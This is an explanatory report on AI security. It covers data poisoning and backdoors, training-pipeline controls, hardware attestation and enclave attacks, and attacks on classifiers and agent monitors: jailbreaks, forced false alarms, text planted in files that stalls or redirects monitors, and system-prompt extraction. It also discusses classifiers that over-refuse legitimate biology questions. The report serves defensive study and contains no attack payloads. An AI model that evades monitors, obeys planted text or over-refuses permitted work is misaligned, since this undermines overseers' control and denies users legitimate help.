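The training record also has to be accurate. Testing a model on a thousand requests shows how it behaves on those requests, even if the training record is false. But the evaluator also needs to predict how the model will behave on requests that nobody tried, and a backdoor makes that prediction unreliable. With an accurate record, the evaluator can see what else to look for. If the record lists an unexplained batch of conversations about one politician, the evaluator knows which name to ask about. Lamerton and Roger's auditors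 lacked this information.

Safety evaluation therefore depends on integrity, but integrity is not enough, because an accurate record of the training data can list a web page that nobody recognised as poisoned.

### Controls from collection to release

Banerjee and Aarne propose controls for each stage. They warn that many would slow developers down, and their report is a list of recommendations, so it does not show that any company follows them. In the order of the pipeline:

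1. Record where data comes from. For web pages this means the address and the date, and for machine-written text the model that wrote it. If that model later turns out to be faulty, the developer can find its output and remove it, whether the fault came from an attacker or a bug.
2. Hash the files and sign the hashes. A cryptographic hash is a short number computed from a file, and in practice any change to the file produces a different number. Comparing hashes reveals a damaged disk or a mislabelled file as well as a deliberate swap. But an intruder can replace a plain hash along with the file, as with a checksum, so the developer signs it with a secret key.
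3. Require two people to approve changes to datasets, filters and released models. The second person can catch a colleague's slip, provided they look before they approve. This control is weakest against executives, who can often override it.
4. Plant known bad samples to test the filter. If they get through, somebody has sabotaged the filter or it has simply stopped working.
5. Keep records that reveal tampering. One way is to chain the entries, so that the hash of each entry also covers the hash before it: h(n) = H(entry n, h(n−1)). Anyone who rewrites an old entry then changes every later hash. This exposes the forgery only if somebody outside the forger's control holds a recent hash to compare.
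6. Make training runs reproducible. An auditor could then repeat a run from the recorded data and code and check that the same weights come out. A mismatch would expose unrecorded data, and it would also expose an ordinary programming error.
7. Before and after release, check that the model on the servers has the same hash as the checkpoint that passed the tests. Banerjee and Aarne would ideally run this check through hardware.

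Reproducible training runs are the furthest from practical use. Training is not deterministic at present, so repeating a run gives slightly different weights even if nobody has tampered with it. The weights also change at every step, so there is no fixed hash to check them against during training. Saving the weights at every step would give a complete record, but 100,000 steps of a model with two terabytes of weights would fill 200,000 terabytes. An auditor could save money by repeating only a few stretches between saved checkpoints. But if somebody had tampered with one stretch in a thousand, repeating ten at random would find it only 1% of the time.

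Most of these measures reinforce safety directly because they catch honest mistakes. Signatures and secrecy about the filter's design are exceptions. A plain hash already detects every accident that a signature would. Keeping the design secret makes the filter harder to evade, but catches no mistakes and may cause some. Banerjee and Aarne concede that dividing the work among teams that cannot see each other's part could produce worse filters.

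### Publishing the data recipe

Some developers publish their data recipe, meaning the sources of their training data and the tools that filtered it, which lets outsiders check the training record. Openness about the data also lets researchers study poisoning safely. For example, the developers of Gaperon-8B planted a harmless trigger in its pre-training data, a few words of Latin that make the model switch from English to French. Because other researchers knew about the trigger, *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) could trace how it works inside the model.

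But a poisoner can read the recipe too. Graf and colleagues point out that an attacker could use it to choose better targets and write text that passes the filters, though nobody has measured how much this would help. Their own figures allow a rough upper limit. They studied poison planted in the comment sections of web pages, and estimated the chance that an attempt on a random page ends up in the training data:

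share of pages with comments × share of comments extracted × share that pass the filters = 0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 = about 0.13%

Anyone can see which pages have comments, so a sensible attacker would target only those. To get 250 poisoned pages into the data, the attacker would have to comment on about 250 / (0.719 × 0.055), or 6,300 pages. If the recipe were public and revealed enough to get every comment past the filters, about 350 pages would be enough. Keeping the recipe secret therefore multiplies the attacker's work by at most 18. That hardly matters to someone whose software posts comments automatically, but it could matter for an attack that needs far more poison, like the one on Hu's agents. These numbers come from simulated comments and one public set of filters, so the numbers for another developer could differ a lot.

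Auditors may gain less from the training recipe than they hope. Banerjee and Aarne describe a data-poisoning attack called Phantom Transfer. Even a language model given an exact description of the attack failed to pick out the poisoned examples. Public data will expose crude poisoning and false claims about sources, but auditors may miss attacks like this one.

Much of this conflict depends on timing. Once a developer has fixed the data for a model, publishing the recipe cannot help anyone poison that model. The developer could publish a hash of the dataset before training and the recipe afterward, and outsiders who obtained the data could confirm that it had not changed in between. Publishing the recipe still puts the next model at risk if the developer collects from the same sources and uses the same filters. The developer can reduce this risk by changing the filters between models, or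 by publishing the sources and showing the filters only to auditors. Some risk will persist because good sources are scarce and developers will reuse them, so a poisoner who knows the last model's sources can guess the next one's.

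## Hardware attestation and trusted execution

A developer can encrypt a model on disk and between machines, but must decrypt it to run it. Whoever controls the machine can then normally copy the weights, read the user's text or switch off a safeguard. A trusted execution environment, or enclave, is a hardware-isolated area that even the machine's owner or operator is not meant to be able to read or alter. Attestation is evidence, signed by the hardware, of which software it is running. Together, they let someone decide remotely whether to trust a machine with a secret.

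### From a key in the chip to a decrypted model

It would be simpler to compute on encrypted data and never decrypt it, but Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025) notes that methods for doing this cannot yet handle the scale of AI models. Enclaves work as follows:

1. The chip maker puts a secret key in the chip. The chip can sign messages with the key, but nobody is supposed to be able to read it out. Anyone can check the signatures with a matching public key.
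2. As the machine starts, it hashes each piece of software before running it and combines the hashes: m(n) = H(m(n−1), hash of component n). The final value, called the measurement, changes if anyone alters, removes or reorders a component.
3. The enclave creates a fresh pair of encryption keys and keeps the private one. The chip signs a report that contains the measurement and the public one.
4. A remote verifier checks the signature and compares the measurement with a list of approved values.
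5. If both are in order, a keyserver encrypts the key to the model weights so that only the enclave's private key can open it.

The fresh keys in step 3 stop an impostor from obtaining the weights by passing along a genuine machine's report, because the impostor would receive an encrypted message without the key to decrypt it.

Suppose a developer wants its weights to decrypt only on servers that run an approved classifier. Its engineers review a package containing a program that loads the model and a classifier that checks each request, and they add the package's measurement to the keyserver's list. If an employee removes the classifier to get unfiltered answers, the measurement changes and the keyserver does not send the key. A thief who copies the weights from the disk gets a file that only an approved enclave can decrypt, and so cannot run the model without the classifier.

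Trusted execution protects model weights only if the developer secures every copy. Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that an insecure backup can defeat this protection. For models with dangerous capabilities, they suggest sealing the weights from the start of pre-training, so that even the owner cannot read them directly.

The scheme also makes repairs slower. When engineers fix a flaw in the classifier, the measurement changes, so they must get the new version approved before any server can use it. They must also remove the old version from the list, or an attacker could keep running it. The design in Anthropic's *Confidential Inference via Trusted Virtual Machines* (2025) reduces this problem by keeping the trusted part small. Only a short loader program handles decrypted data, and engineers can change most of the surrounding software without affecting confidentiality. The post suggests that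 the loader might one day require a signature from a safety classifier before it runs the model, which would have much the same effect as the example above.

### Uses for safety and security

The most obvious use of enclaves is to guard the weights, and RAND strongly recommends them for its top two security levels. The same isolation can protect users. Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe three parties to a typical request: the model's owner, the user, and the cloud company that runs the machines. The owner wants to hide the weights from the other two, and the user wants to hide the conversation. A system can protect either or both.

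Attestation can also provide the hardware check that Banerjee and Aarne want, which confirms that the deployed model is the one that passed the tests. For this, the measurement has to cover a hash of the weights as well as the software. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a self-driving car whose operator could prove in court which model was driving during an accident and that the model had passed an audit.

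Schnabl and colleagues designed their system for a developer and an auditor who distrust each other. The developer won't hand over the weights, and the auditor won't hand over the test questions, because a developer who has them can train the model to pass. Instead, they send encrypted copies to an enclave running software that both can inspect. The enclave runs the test and releases a single overall score. The chip signs a statement linking the score to hashes of the model, the test code and the questions, and the enclave publishes it in a public log. A user can later ask for proof that an answer came from the model with that score.

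A prototype on Amazon's cloud ran 500 prompts from each of three standard tests through a small model, Llama 3.1 8B. It worked, but its enclave used ordinary processors and produced only 1.84 tokens per second, compared with 202 on a graphics processing unit (GPU), the kind of chip that runs most large models. At the paper's prices, 100,000 tokens cost $5.80 in the enclave, about 48 times the $0.12 they cost on the GPU. The paper's headline figure of 21.7 compares the GPU with an ordinary processor outside an enclave.

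Memory limits also forced the team to test a compressed copy of the model. It scored 51.4% on a general knowledge test, compared with 58.9% for the uncompressed model, though other settings differed too. The system can prove that the compressed copy came from the full model, but not that the two behave alike. A developer who deploys the full model therefore can't use the copy's results to prove how the deployed model behaves. A GPU enclave big enough for the full model would remove this weakness.

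Governments that agreed to limit large training runs could use attestation to check each other's compliance. Each data centre would send signed reports of the software on its chips, and the other side could confirm, for example, that the chips were serving customers rather than training a new model. Neither side would have to reveal weights or customer data. But the reports would cover only the chips that each government declared, so inspectors would still need another way to find hidden data centres.

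### What companies run and what it costs

Companies already sell or operate such systems. Apple's Private Cloud Compute handles AI requests that are too demanding for the user's device, and Schnabl and colleagues cite it as a precedent for letting outsiders inspect the software a server runs. Cohere's *Security Model* describes a service called Model Vault Encrypted, which aims to prevent everyone involved, including Cohere, from reading prompts or answers. The service runs in enclaves on the main processor and the GPU, according to Cohere's *Confidential Computing Primer*. Anthropic called its 2025 work an early sketch and said it was too soon to know what products would follow. A forum post, *Private AI clouds are the future of inference*, gives a probability of about 70% that both OpenAI and Anthropic will launch such a service by mid-2027.

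The slowdown from trusted execution depends on the chips and even more on the software. *Confidential LLM Inference* (Chrapek and Copik, 2025) measured a 4–8% loss of throughput on Nvidia's H100 GPUs, and the loss shrank as the machine handled more text at once. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) tested the newer B200 by running the same work on the same machine with protection on and off.

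| Work on Nvidia GPUs with protection on | Loss of output | Measured by |
|---|---|---|
| Running models on H100s | 4–8% | Chrapek and Copik |
| Running a model on one B200, tuned software | Under 1% | Asad and Grunseid |
| Running a model on four B200s, tuned software | About 1.5% | Asad and Grunseid |
| Running a model on eight B200s, tuned software | About 3% | Asad and Grunseid |
| Running a model on one B200, unmodified software | About 35–39% | Asad and Grunseid |
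| Training on eight B200s | 10–13% | Asad and Grunseid |

Trusted execution barely slows calculations, but it does slow communication, because the machine encrypts data sent between the processor and the GPUs and from one GPU to another. Each instruction sent to a GPU takes about 12 microseconds longer. In one test, software that sent 181 separate instructions to produce each token took 2.41 times as long with trusted execution on. When the software bundled those instructions into one package, it took 1.04 times as long.

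Asad and Grunseid work for Confidential.ai, which has a commercial interest in low overhead figures, but their method is sound and Nvidia reports similar results. They did not test whether the protection holds against an attacker. They also used a single machine, while frontier training runs use thousands, so the overhead of attesting one is still unknown. For running models, an overhead of a few per cent is small, and a developer who finds it too high probably needs better software.

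### What a valid report leaves open

A valid report shows which code the machine loaded, but that code may still be flawed, so attestation is only as useful as the review behind the list of approved code and weights. If an approved classifier misses half of all dangerous requests, every server running it will still produce a valid report. A model with a backdoor will too, if someone approved its weights, because the hash will match.

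The measurement is also taken when the software loads, so an attacker who later exploits a bug in the running program may leave the measurement unchanged. This is another reason to keep the trusted part small, since reviewers are more likely to find the bugs in a short program.

Enclaves can hinder some safety research. They disable debugging and profiling tools because these could leak secrets, but researchers who use probes to look for backdoors need to read a model's internal activity. They would have to build the probe into the approved software, and they could not improvise a new one when something looked odd. This conflict is mild because the developer can keep a separate, well-guarded machine for research.

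Everyone also has to trust the chip maker, which could keep a copy of the secret key or sign false keys. A government is unlikely to accept this if the maker is in a rival country. Outsiders have only begun to examine how some of the systems work. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025), for example, set out to explain the inner workings of Nvidia's GPU protection so that later researchers could look for flaws.

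Schnabl and colleagues suggest repeating an audit on several makers' hardware. This makes the result harder to forge but the secrets easier to steal. Suppose each of three makers' enclaves has a 10% chance of being broken, independently of the others. If a verifier insists that all three reports agree, then

chance that an attacker can forge the result = 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.1%

chance that an attacker can steal the weights = 1 − 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = about 27%

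Repeating an audit in several enclaves makes the result harder to forge, because an attacker must break every enclave, but it also makes the weights easier to steal, because breaking one is enough. Repetition therefore makes sense for an open-weight model and much less sense for a secret one. Attacks in 2025 also showed that real enclaves do not fail independently.

### Physical attacks and the vendors' replies

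Three attacks published in 2025, called WireTap, Battering RAM and TEE.fail, used a small device connected between a server's processor and its memory. The first two worked only on an older type of memory. TEE.fail worked on the type in current servers, according to SecurityWeek. The paper *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) reports that hobbyists could build the device for under $1,000, whereas earlier work put the cost of such equipment at around $170,000.

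The team watched encrypted data move to and from the memory of a fully updated Intel machine and recovered a secret key used to sign its attestation reports. Anyone with this key can sign a report for any software. The team also used an Nvidia report from another computer to make an unprotected machine appear protected. This kind of attack could fool the keyserver in the earlier example into sending its key to a server with no classifier. The attack also affected AMD's enclaves.

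Intel said in *TEE.fail* (2025) that it does not undertake to prevent physical attacks of this type. AMD said in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) that it had no plans for a fix, for the same reason. In *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing*, AMD gave the same answer to a separate attack. Chuang and colleagues report that Intel told them an update could not repair the memory encryption of existing processors.

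The vendors' position is consistent because they design these enclaves for data centres where the operator secures the building. But many customers buy enclaves so that they don't have to trust the operator. How much the attacks matter therefore depends on who has physical access to the machine. A developer guarding weights in its own data centre mainly fears remote intruders, who cannot attach a device to the memory. Anthropic's design explicitly relies on its cloud providers for physical security. The attacks matter more to a developer that installs its model on a customer's premises, and most to a government checking a rival's data centre, where the owner has physical access and a reason to cheat.

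Tom's Hardware's *Researchers attack AMD's Infinity Fabric to bypass hardware security protections* describes Fabricked, a 2026 attack on AMD's enclaves that works entirely through software, so physical security would not have stopped it. It let a malicious cloud host read and change protected memory and forge attestation reports, and it succeeded every time. Vendors can often fix such flaws with an update, and verifiers can then refuse any machine that lacks it. But until the update, the enclave doesn't protect against someone who has already found the flaw, so it should be one layer of defence among several.

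### When the enclave hides misuse

An enclave that hides prompts from the operator also hides misuse. Pattern Labs and Anthropic write that users should be able to confirm that nobody saves or logs their data in readable form. But developers use those logs to investigate suspicious accounts. If someone spends a week asking a model how to attack a water plant, the operator of a perfectly private service will see only heavy use by one customer.

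This is a real conflict, because spending more money would not let an operator read conversations that the enclave hides from it. The model can still refuse requests, since that behavior is in its weights, and a classifier inside the enclave can block a dangerous answer without revealing the user's question to anyone outside. But the operator can no longer find out who is trying to get dangerous answers or how.

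One possible answer is for the classifier to release only a flag, such as "account 4071, weapons". The operator could then close accounts that collect many flags, and attestation would let users confirm that the enclave releases nothing else. This is a good idea, but it leaves several problems.

False alarms are the biggest. Suppose one conversation in 100,000 is dangerous, and the classifier catches 90% of those while wrongly flagging 0.1% of the rest. In ten million conversations:

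dangerous conversations flagged = 100 × 0.9 = 90

harmless conversations flagged = 9,999,900 × 0.001 = about 10,000

Fewer than one flag in a hundred would be correct. Normally, staff could read the flagged conversations and dismiss most of the flags. If the operator can see only the flags, it must either punish thousands of innocent users or ignore most of the warnings. Counting flags per account helps, but a toxicologist's legitimate work will also trigger many flags.

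The operator would also find it hard to improve the classifier. Developers find a classifier's misses and false alarms by studying real conversations, which they couldn't do here. They could still hire people to attack a test copy, but those people may not think of what real criminals try. Someone could also split a dangerous project into harmless-looking questions across many conversations. The classifier would be unable to connect them, because Schnabl and colleagues' design starts each session with an empty memory to protect privacy.

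Users have to trust the classifier. A yes-or-no flag reveals little about a conversation, but whoever writes the classifier chooses what the flag reveals. A government could require one that flags criticism of the president. Publishing the classifier would let users check for this, but it would also let attackers practise evading it on their own computers. An independent auditor could instead inspect it in private and publish its hash so that users could confirm that the approved version was running, though they would then have to trust the auditor.

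A better compromise may be for the enclave to release the flagged conversations themselves, encrypted so that only a small review team can read them. In the example, the team could read about 0.1% of conversations, and the rest would stay private. Users would lose the promise that nobody can ever read their prompts, but they would know the rule in advance, and attestation would show that the operator could not secretly widen it. That seems a reasonable tradeoff for a model that could help with weapons. A model without that ability could be run with full privacy and little loss of safety.

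### Chip location checks and remote disabling

Attestation also lets a chip prove its identity, and governments want to use this to find smuggled chips. The United States restricts exports of advanced AI chips to China, but a Financial Times investigation cited in Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* found that $1 billion of Nvidia chips had reached China in three months. Smugglers often buy through a shell company in a country such as Malaysia, relabel the chips and ship them to China.

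In a delay-based location check, a server at a known place sends the chip a message, and the chip sends back a signed reply. No signal travels faster than light, which covers 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so

distance ≤ 300 km × round-trip time in milliseconds / 2

If a chip answers a server in Kuala Lumpur within 10 milliseconds, it is at most 1,500 kilometres away, so it cannot be in Shenzhen, which is about 2,500 kilometres away. A slow reply proves little, because the network may be busy. An owner can make a chip seem further away than it is but not nearer. Transformer reports that someone has demonstrated the method on H100s.

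These location checks assume that the chip's key is still secret. If a smuggler extracts the key, a computer in Malaysia can answer the check in place of a chip in Shenzhen. TEE.fail recovered the key of an Intel processor rather than an Nvidia GPU, so it did not break this check directly, but it suggests that a GPU's key might also be recovered. Chuang and colleagues recommend location checks as a defence against physical attacks, since users could then refuse machines outside secure data centres. This reasoning can be circular, because a location check that relies on a key in the chip is itself vulnerable to physical attack. A cloud company can avoid this problem by keeping its own list of machines and vouching for them, though users then have to trust that company.

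Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025 to address chip smuggling. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a version 42–0 in March 2026. Supporters said it would introduce location verification, according to Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*. But ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화* (2026) reported that this version did not require companies to build in location tracking or remote disabling, and instead accepted some existing business practices.

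By November the Senate had put the Act in its version of the annual defence bill, though the Trump administration had not endorsed it, according to *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (The Korea Times, 2026). In early December, the last committee chairman whose consent was needed agreed to keep the Act in the final package. *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* (Eastland) describes a requirement for either location tracking or inventory monitoring on advanced chips sent abroad. Congress had not yet passed the package, but it has passed a defence bill every year for half a century.

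Chip companies resisted tracking, which an industry group that includes Nvidia had called untested and possibly infeasible. Eastland reports that in the week of the December agreement, Nvidia then announced that companies outside the US that rent out its chips would have to use its Fleet Intelligence software, which can track the chips' location for government audits. That makes the claim of infeasibility hard to maintain, although software that reports a location is easier to build than a check that a determined smuggler cannot fool.

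Tracking also creates security risks. A central record of where the world's best chips are would interest spies and saboteurs, and tracking software on a machine that holds model weights gives intruders one more program to attack. Designers can keep these risks small. The chip only has to sign a reply, so the tracker needs no access to the weights and no permission to change anything.

Remote disabling is more dangerous than location checks because the chip must accept an order to stop. It could make smuggled chips worthless, and it might stop a stolen model running on them. But an attacker who obtained the disabling key could shut down a hospital's computers or a whole country's AI services. Requiring several people to approve each order would make one stolen key useless, though it would also slow the response in an emergency. Another design makes chips stop unless they receive a fresh licence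 every few weeks. This leaves no order to forge, but an attacker could still stop the chips by blocking the licences for long enough. In both designs, the mechanism that lets a government stop a chip against its owner's wishes may let an attacker do the same. Location checks avoid that risk, which is a good reason to require them first and to leave disabling out until someone has shown that its controls can withstand a hostile state.

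## Attacks on safeguards and classifiers

Attestation can prove that an approved classifier is running, but it doesn't prevent attacks on the classifier itself. Every safeguard removes some risks but adds others, because it is a new component that reads untrusted text, has privileges such as blocking requests or reading private conversations, and can fail.

### The path of a request

In a typical chatbot, a request takes this path:

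request → input classifier → model → output classifier → answer

An input classifier can block the user's text before the model processes it. If the text gets through, the model may still refuse. An output classifier checks the answer as the model writes it and can cut it off. Both classifiers can send flags to account-level review, where staff or software look for patterns across conversations and can close an account. AI agents often also have a monitor that checks each action before the agent carries it out. The monitor is usually another language model, and it also reads the web pages or files that the agent is working with.

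Attackers can make these safeguards fail in four ways:

- Evasion: harmful text gets past the safeguard. This is a failure of integrity, because the safeguard no longer does its job.
- Forced false alarms: an attacker makes the safeguard block harmless text, so honest users lose the service. This is a failure of availability.
- Hidden instructions: a monitor obeys text that it should only be judging. This is also a failure of integrity.
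- Leakage: outsiders learn the safeguard's rules or recover dangerous examples from its training data. This is a failure of confidentiality.

### Constitutional Classifiers

Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) reports unusually detailed results on evasion. The method starts from a "constitution", a list of plain-language rules about what is allowed. For example, the model may explain high-school chemistry but not how to purify restricted chemicals. A helpful-only model writes examples of allowed and prohibited requests and answers, and the developers add translations, paraphrases and known jailbreaks. The input and output classifiers learn from these examples. At every token, the output classifier estimates how likely the complete answer is to be harmful and stops the answer if the estimate passes a threshold.

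Anthropic invited 405 people to attack a prototype and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, a method that works on nearly all questions in a field. About 183 actively took part, spending an estimated 3,000 hours or more. Nobody got answers to all ten forbidden questions with even half the detail an unguarded model would give. But the prototype also refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, which would have made it unusable as a product.

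A later version refused over 95% of jailbreak attempts unlike those in its training data, compared with 14% for the model's trained refusals alone. It raised refusals on real traffic by 0.38 percentage points and compute use by 23.7%. The 95% comes from automated tests, and human attackers adapt better than automated tests do. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that participants in a bounty programme found one universal jailbreak.

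Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) describe two weaknesses of this design in *Constitutional Classifiers++*. Attackers could split a harmful request into harmless-looking pieces. They could also have the model disguise its answer, which then looked innocent because the output classifier could not see the request. The team therefore built an "exchange classifier" that reads the answer together with the request.

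Reading both cost 50% more, so the team then put a cheaper check in front. In the final system, a probe reads the model's internal activity and screens all traffic. It passes about 5.5% of it to an exchange classifier, and the system combines the two scores:

final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

The combination works better than either part alone because they make different mistakes. Frequent false alarms from the probe are also tolerable, since they lead to a second check rather than a refusal.

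| System | Computing cost (first generation = 100) | Serious jailbreaks per million attempts | Real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| First generation | 100 | 18.7 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 8.9 | 0.038% |
| Two classifiers in sequence | 27.8 | 8.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then classifier | 3.5 | 5.1 | 0.050% |

A serious jailbreak here is one that got the model to answer more than five of eight target questions in at least half the detail an unguarded model gave. Anthropic estimates that the final system uses about 1% as much computation as running the model.

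The reduction in compute is the most convincing result. The gain in robustness is less certain because the number of jailbreaks is so small. Testers found one serious jailbreak in about 198,000 attempts on the final system. At the first generation's rate, they would have found 3.7 on average, with about a 12% chance of finding one or none. Anthropic also claims an 87% drop in refusals, but the baseline is the 0.38% reported in the original paper. Compared with the first-generation system in the table, which used stricter limits on false alarms, the drop is about 32%.

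No tester found a universal jailbreak for the final system, but Cunningham and colleagues report in a footnote that outside experts found some for the version with two classifiers in sequence, with substantial effort and automated tools.

### What hardening costs honest users

Qi and colleagues give two examples from earlier machine learning of defences that make attacks harder but lose some accuracy when nobody is attacking. In adversarial training, developers train the model on inputs altered to fool it. In randomised smoothing, the system adds random noise to many copies of an input and takes a majority vote of the model's predictions.

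Suppose a classifier is right 95% of the time using one clue that attackers cannot change, and 99% of the time when it also uses many small clues in the wording. Attackers can change the wording, so a classifier that must withstand them has to ignore those small clues. Its accuracy is then 95%, even when nobody is attacking it.

Unlike hardening the model itself, adding a separate classifier leaves the model's weights unchanged, so requests that get through receive the same answers as before. However, the classifier wrongly blocks some legitimate requests. The developer can lower its threshold to stop more attacks, but this also blocks more legitimate requests.

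Recent results still show a trade-off, but a milder one. Using better training data, Anthropic replaced a prototype that refused 44% of traffic with a version that covered the same weapons topics, refused about 1.74%, and let fewer attacks through, so most of the prototype's refusals were due to its design. But the last step in the table improved robustness while raising refusals from 0.036% to 0.050%, and Cunningham and colleagues found that their probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the external classifiers did.

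Refusals also fall unevenly across users, which the average rate does not show. At 0.05%, a system refuses one request in 2,000, which most people would not notice. Chemists and biologists get far more of the refusals because their ordinary work resembles the forbidden topics. After releasing Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, Anthropic had the system switch to a less capable model when a biology question set off its safeguards. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that an update in August cut these switches by about 85%. If the new safeguards stop as many attacks as the old ones, most of the earlier switches were avoidable.

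False alarms can increase again when developers adapt classifiers to new threats. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic apologised for hiding a safeguard that restricts the use of Fable 5 to develop frontier language models, and made the safeguard visible. The company warned that users might see more false alarms while it refined its classifiers against new threats.

### Forced false alarms and stalled monitors

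An attacker can also make a safeguard block harmless requests. Zhang, Xiong and Mao (2024), in *LLM Safeguard is a Double-Edged Sword*, studied an attacker who can insert a short string into another person's requests, for example by tampering with a saved prompt template. Strings of about 30 characters made Llama Guard 3, an open classifier from Meta, block over 97% of harmless requests. Llama Guard 3 was more vulnerable than the first Llama Guard, perhaps because developers had concentrated on reducing missed attacks.

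The attack was much less effective on GPT-4o, blocking at most 15.5% of requests. Attackers can also cause refusals by tampering with fine-tuning data. After training on 20 poisoned examples, GPT-3.5 refused 78% of harmless requests that contained a trigger phrase, and GPT-4o refused 12.5%.

Two existing defences made the attack less effective on the open models, but they left the safeguards catching under 30% of unsafe requests and blocking over 10% of harmless ones, a severe trade-off between robustness and accuracy. The attack's practical danger was limited because the attacker first had to insert a string into the victim's requests, and a victim who noticed the refusals could find the string and delete it.

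Agents have made such attacks easier to carry out. *From Shield to Target* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack on the language-model monitors that approve an agent's actions. The attacker only has to put text on a web page or in a file that the agent will read. The text makes the monitor reason at great length, and the agent has to wait for its verdict. The attack was developed against one open model, but it made monitors built on eight other models, including Claude, GPT and Gemini models, produce 13 to 63 times as many tokens. Six older attacks of this kind increased the number of tokens by a factor of at most 1.2.

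In a test with a coding agent, one poisoned file raised the time spent on security checks for a single task from about 138 seconds to over 59 minutes. The file stays in the project, so it would also delay the next developer's agent. Some of the poisoned files also caused false alarms, which would have blocked legitimate work. When several agents shared one monitor, a single check took over 12 minutes and the system's throughput fell by 23%. These were laboratory deployments, and nobody seems to have reported such an attack in real use.

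### Instructions hidden in the text under review

The stalled monitors also had an integrity problem. Zhou and colleagues found that the monitors treated the planted text as part of their assignment. This can happen because a language model receives its instructions and the material it should judge as one stream of text. A filter designed to catch hidden instructions gave the planted text less than a 0.1% chance of being an attack, because the text was fluent and resembled a normal safety analysis.

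Zhang and colleagues suggested that models which reason before answering might resist these attacks. That may be true for their strings, which were mostly nonsense, but it is less true for fluent text. In one test, the planted text made GPT-4o-mini take 27.6 times as long and the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 take 6.9 times as long. Zhou and colleagues conclude that the main weakness is instruction-following, because a model that follows its assigned checklist more faithfully also follows a forged one more faithfully.

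An attacker would gain more by getting the monitor to approve a harmful action. Zhou's team did not train its text to do this, so its results measure delay and false alarms, not how often the monitor can be tricked into approving one. But hidden text has already redirected other systems. Qi and colleagues cite a 2024 demonstration in which it made Amazon's business assistant Q produce links that would send the user's chat history to an attacker if clicked. A monitor with similar abilities could leak the conversations it monitors.

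### Leaked rules and dangerous examples

Safeguards can include secret information, such as safety rules in a system prompt. Attackers have extracted the system prompts of many customised versions of ChatGPT. In June 2026, Pliny the Liberator published what he described as Fable 5's system prompt. Anthropic had not confirmed that it was genuine, according to VPNCentral's *Anthropic Disputes Claude Fable 5 Jailbreak Claims After Pliny Posts Alleged Bypass*.

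Zhang and colleagues measured how much an attacker gains from practising on a private copy of a classifier. Their attack on Llama Guard 3 succeeded about 92% of the time with access to the weights and 74% without it, averaged over three ways of inserting the attack string. Keeping the weights secret hindered the attacker but was a weak defence on its own.

The training examples may be more dangerous than the rules. To recognise harmful answers, Anthropic's classifiers need harmful answers to learn from, and a helpful-only model writes them. Part of the output classifier's training also rewards it for predicting the next token of those examples:

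training loss = λ × next-token loss + classification loss

Like any language model, the classifier may memorise some of this text. Ordinary users see only whether the system blocked an answer, so it is hard for them to extract much of the text. Someone who stole the weights could try to extract it directly. Developers should therefore guard the classifier's weights and training data about as carefully as the model the classifier protects.

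### Is a breakable safeguard worse than none?

If attackers can evade a safeguard and also turn it against honest users, whether to remove it depends on who is using the system.

The safeguard causes honest chatbot users little inconvenience at current refusal rates, and it prevents some accidental harm even if determined attackers can break it. Honest users of agents face a harder choice, because a planted file can trigger the monitor and stop their work. But without a monitor to check its actions, the agent could follow harmful instructions in the same file.

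The benefit is clearest against casual misusers, who try a known trick and give up. When Sharma and colleagues replayed a sample of their testers' attacks, 14% succeeded against trained refusals alone and 0.5% succeeded with both classifiers added. The testers were motivated, so casual misusers would probably succeed less often.

Determined attackers will sometimes bypass a safeguard, but doing so can take many hours. Testers spent an average of 27 hours finding each of four universal jailbreaks in the first-generation system, and 100 hours finding one in the exchange classifier. Jailbreaks can also make the model's answers worse. In one test on graduate-level science questions, Claude Opus 4's accuracy fell from 74% to 49% with one method of disguise and to 32% with another.

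Sharma and colleagues argue that partial protection matters because making a weapon takes many steps. In their simplified model, an attacker has a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer at each step. For ten steps:

chance of ten detailed answers = 0.6¹⁰ = about 0.6%

This is too optimistic if the steps are not independent, and a universal jailbreak works on all of them. Attackers can also share jailbreaks or switch to an open-weight model. Rescorla concludes that developers cannot practically prevent misuse by sophisticated users, and calls safeguards on hosted models "modestly effective".

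Still, a modest safeguard is better than none unless it creates a new danger. This can happen if an attacker gains control of the safeguard's privileges, or if the developer trusts the safeguard enough to release a model it would otherwise have held back. The law could encourage such overconfidence. Qi and colleagues think a US company might escape liability when users bypass safeguards that followed best practice. The objection therefore justifies limiting a safeguard's powers and testing it honestly, but not removing it.

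### Whether to block or allow when a check fails

When a safeguard cannot reach a verdict, it can either let the request or action through (failing open) or block it (failing closed). Zhou and colleagues compared the two settings for a monitor overseeing an agent in ten shopping tasks on a website they had built, where the attack was text hidden on the pages. Without the attack, the agent completed five tasks. With the attack and a 30-second limit on each check, it completed six when the monitor failed open and three when the monitor failed closed.

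Failing open led to one more success in ten tasks, which is not a reason to prefer it. The difference could be luck, and in the checkout task the agent submitted a payment although 10 of its 11 checks had timed out. Failing closed blocked 34 of 55 actions. Zhou and colleagues conclude that the attacker wins whether the system fails open or closed.

When a check fails, a single rule for every action must either risk letting an attack through or block legitimate work, but these two losses are rarely equal. If a check on reading a public page times out, allowing the action risks little. If the agent is about to pay someone, delete files or use a password, blocking is usually better, because the user can retry a purchase more easily than recover the money. A system can also ask the user, or drop the suspicious page and continue without it.

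Switching to a less capable model, as Fable 5 does for flagged biology questions, is a useful compromise for a chatbot, but it would not help an agent about to make a payment.

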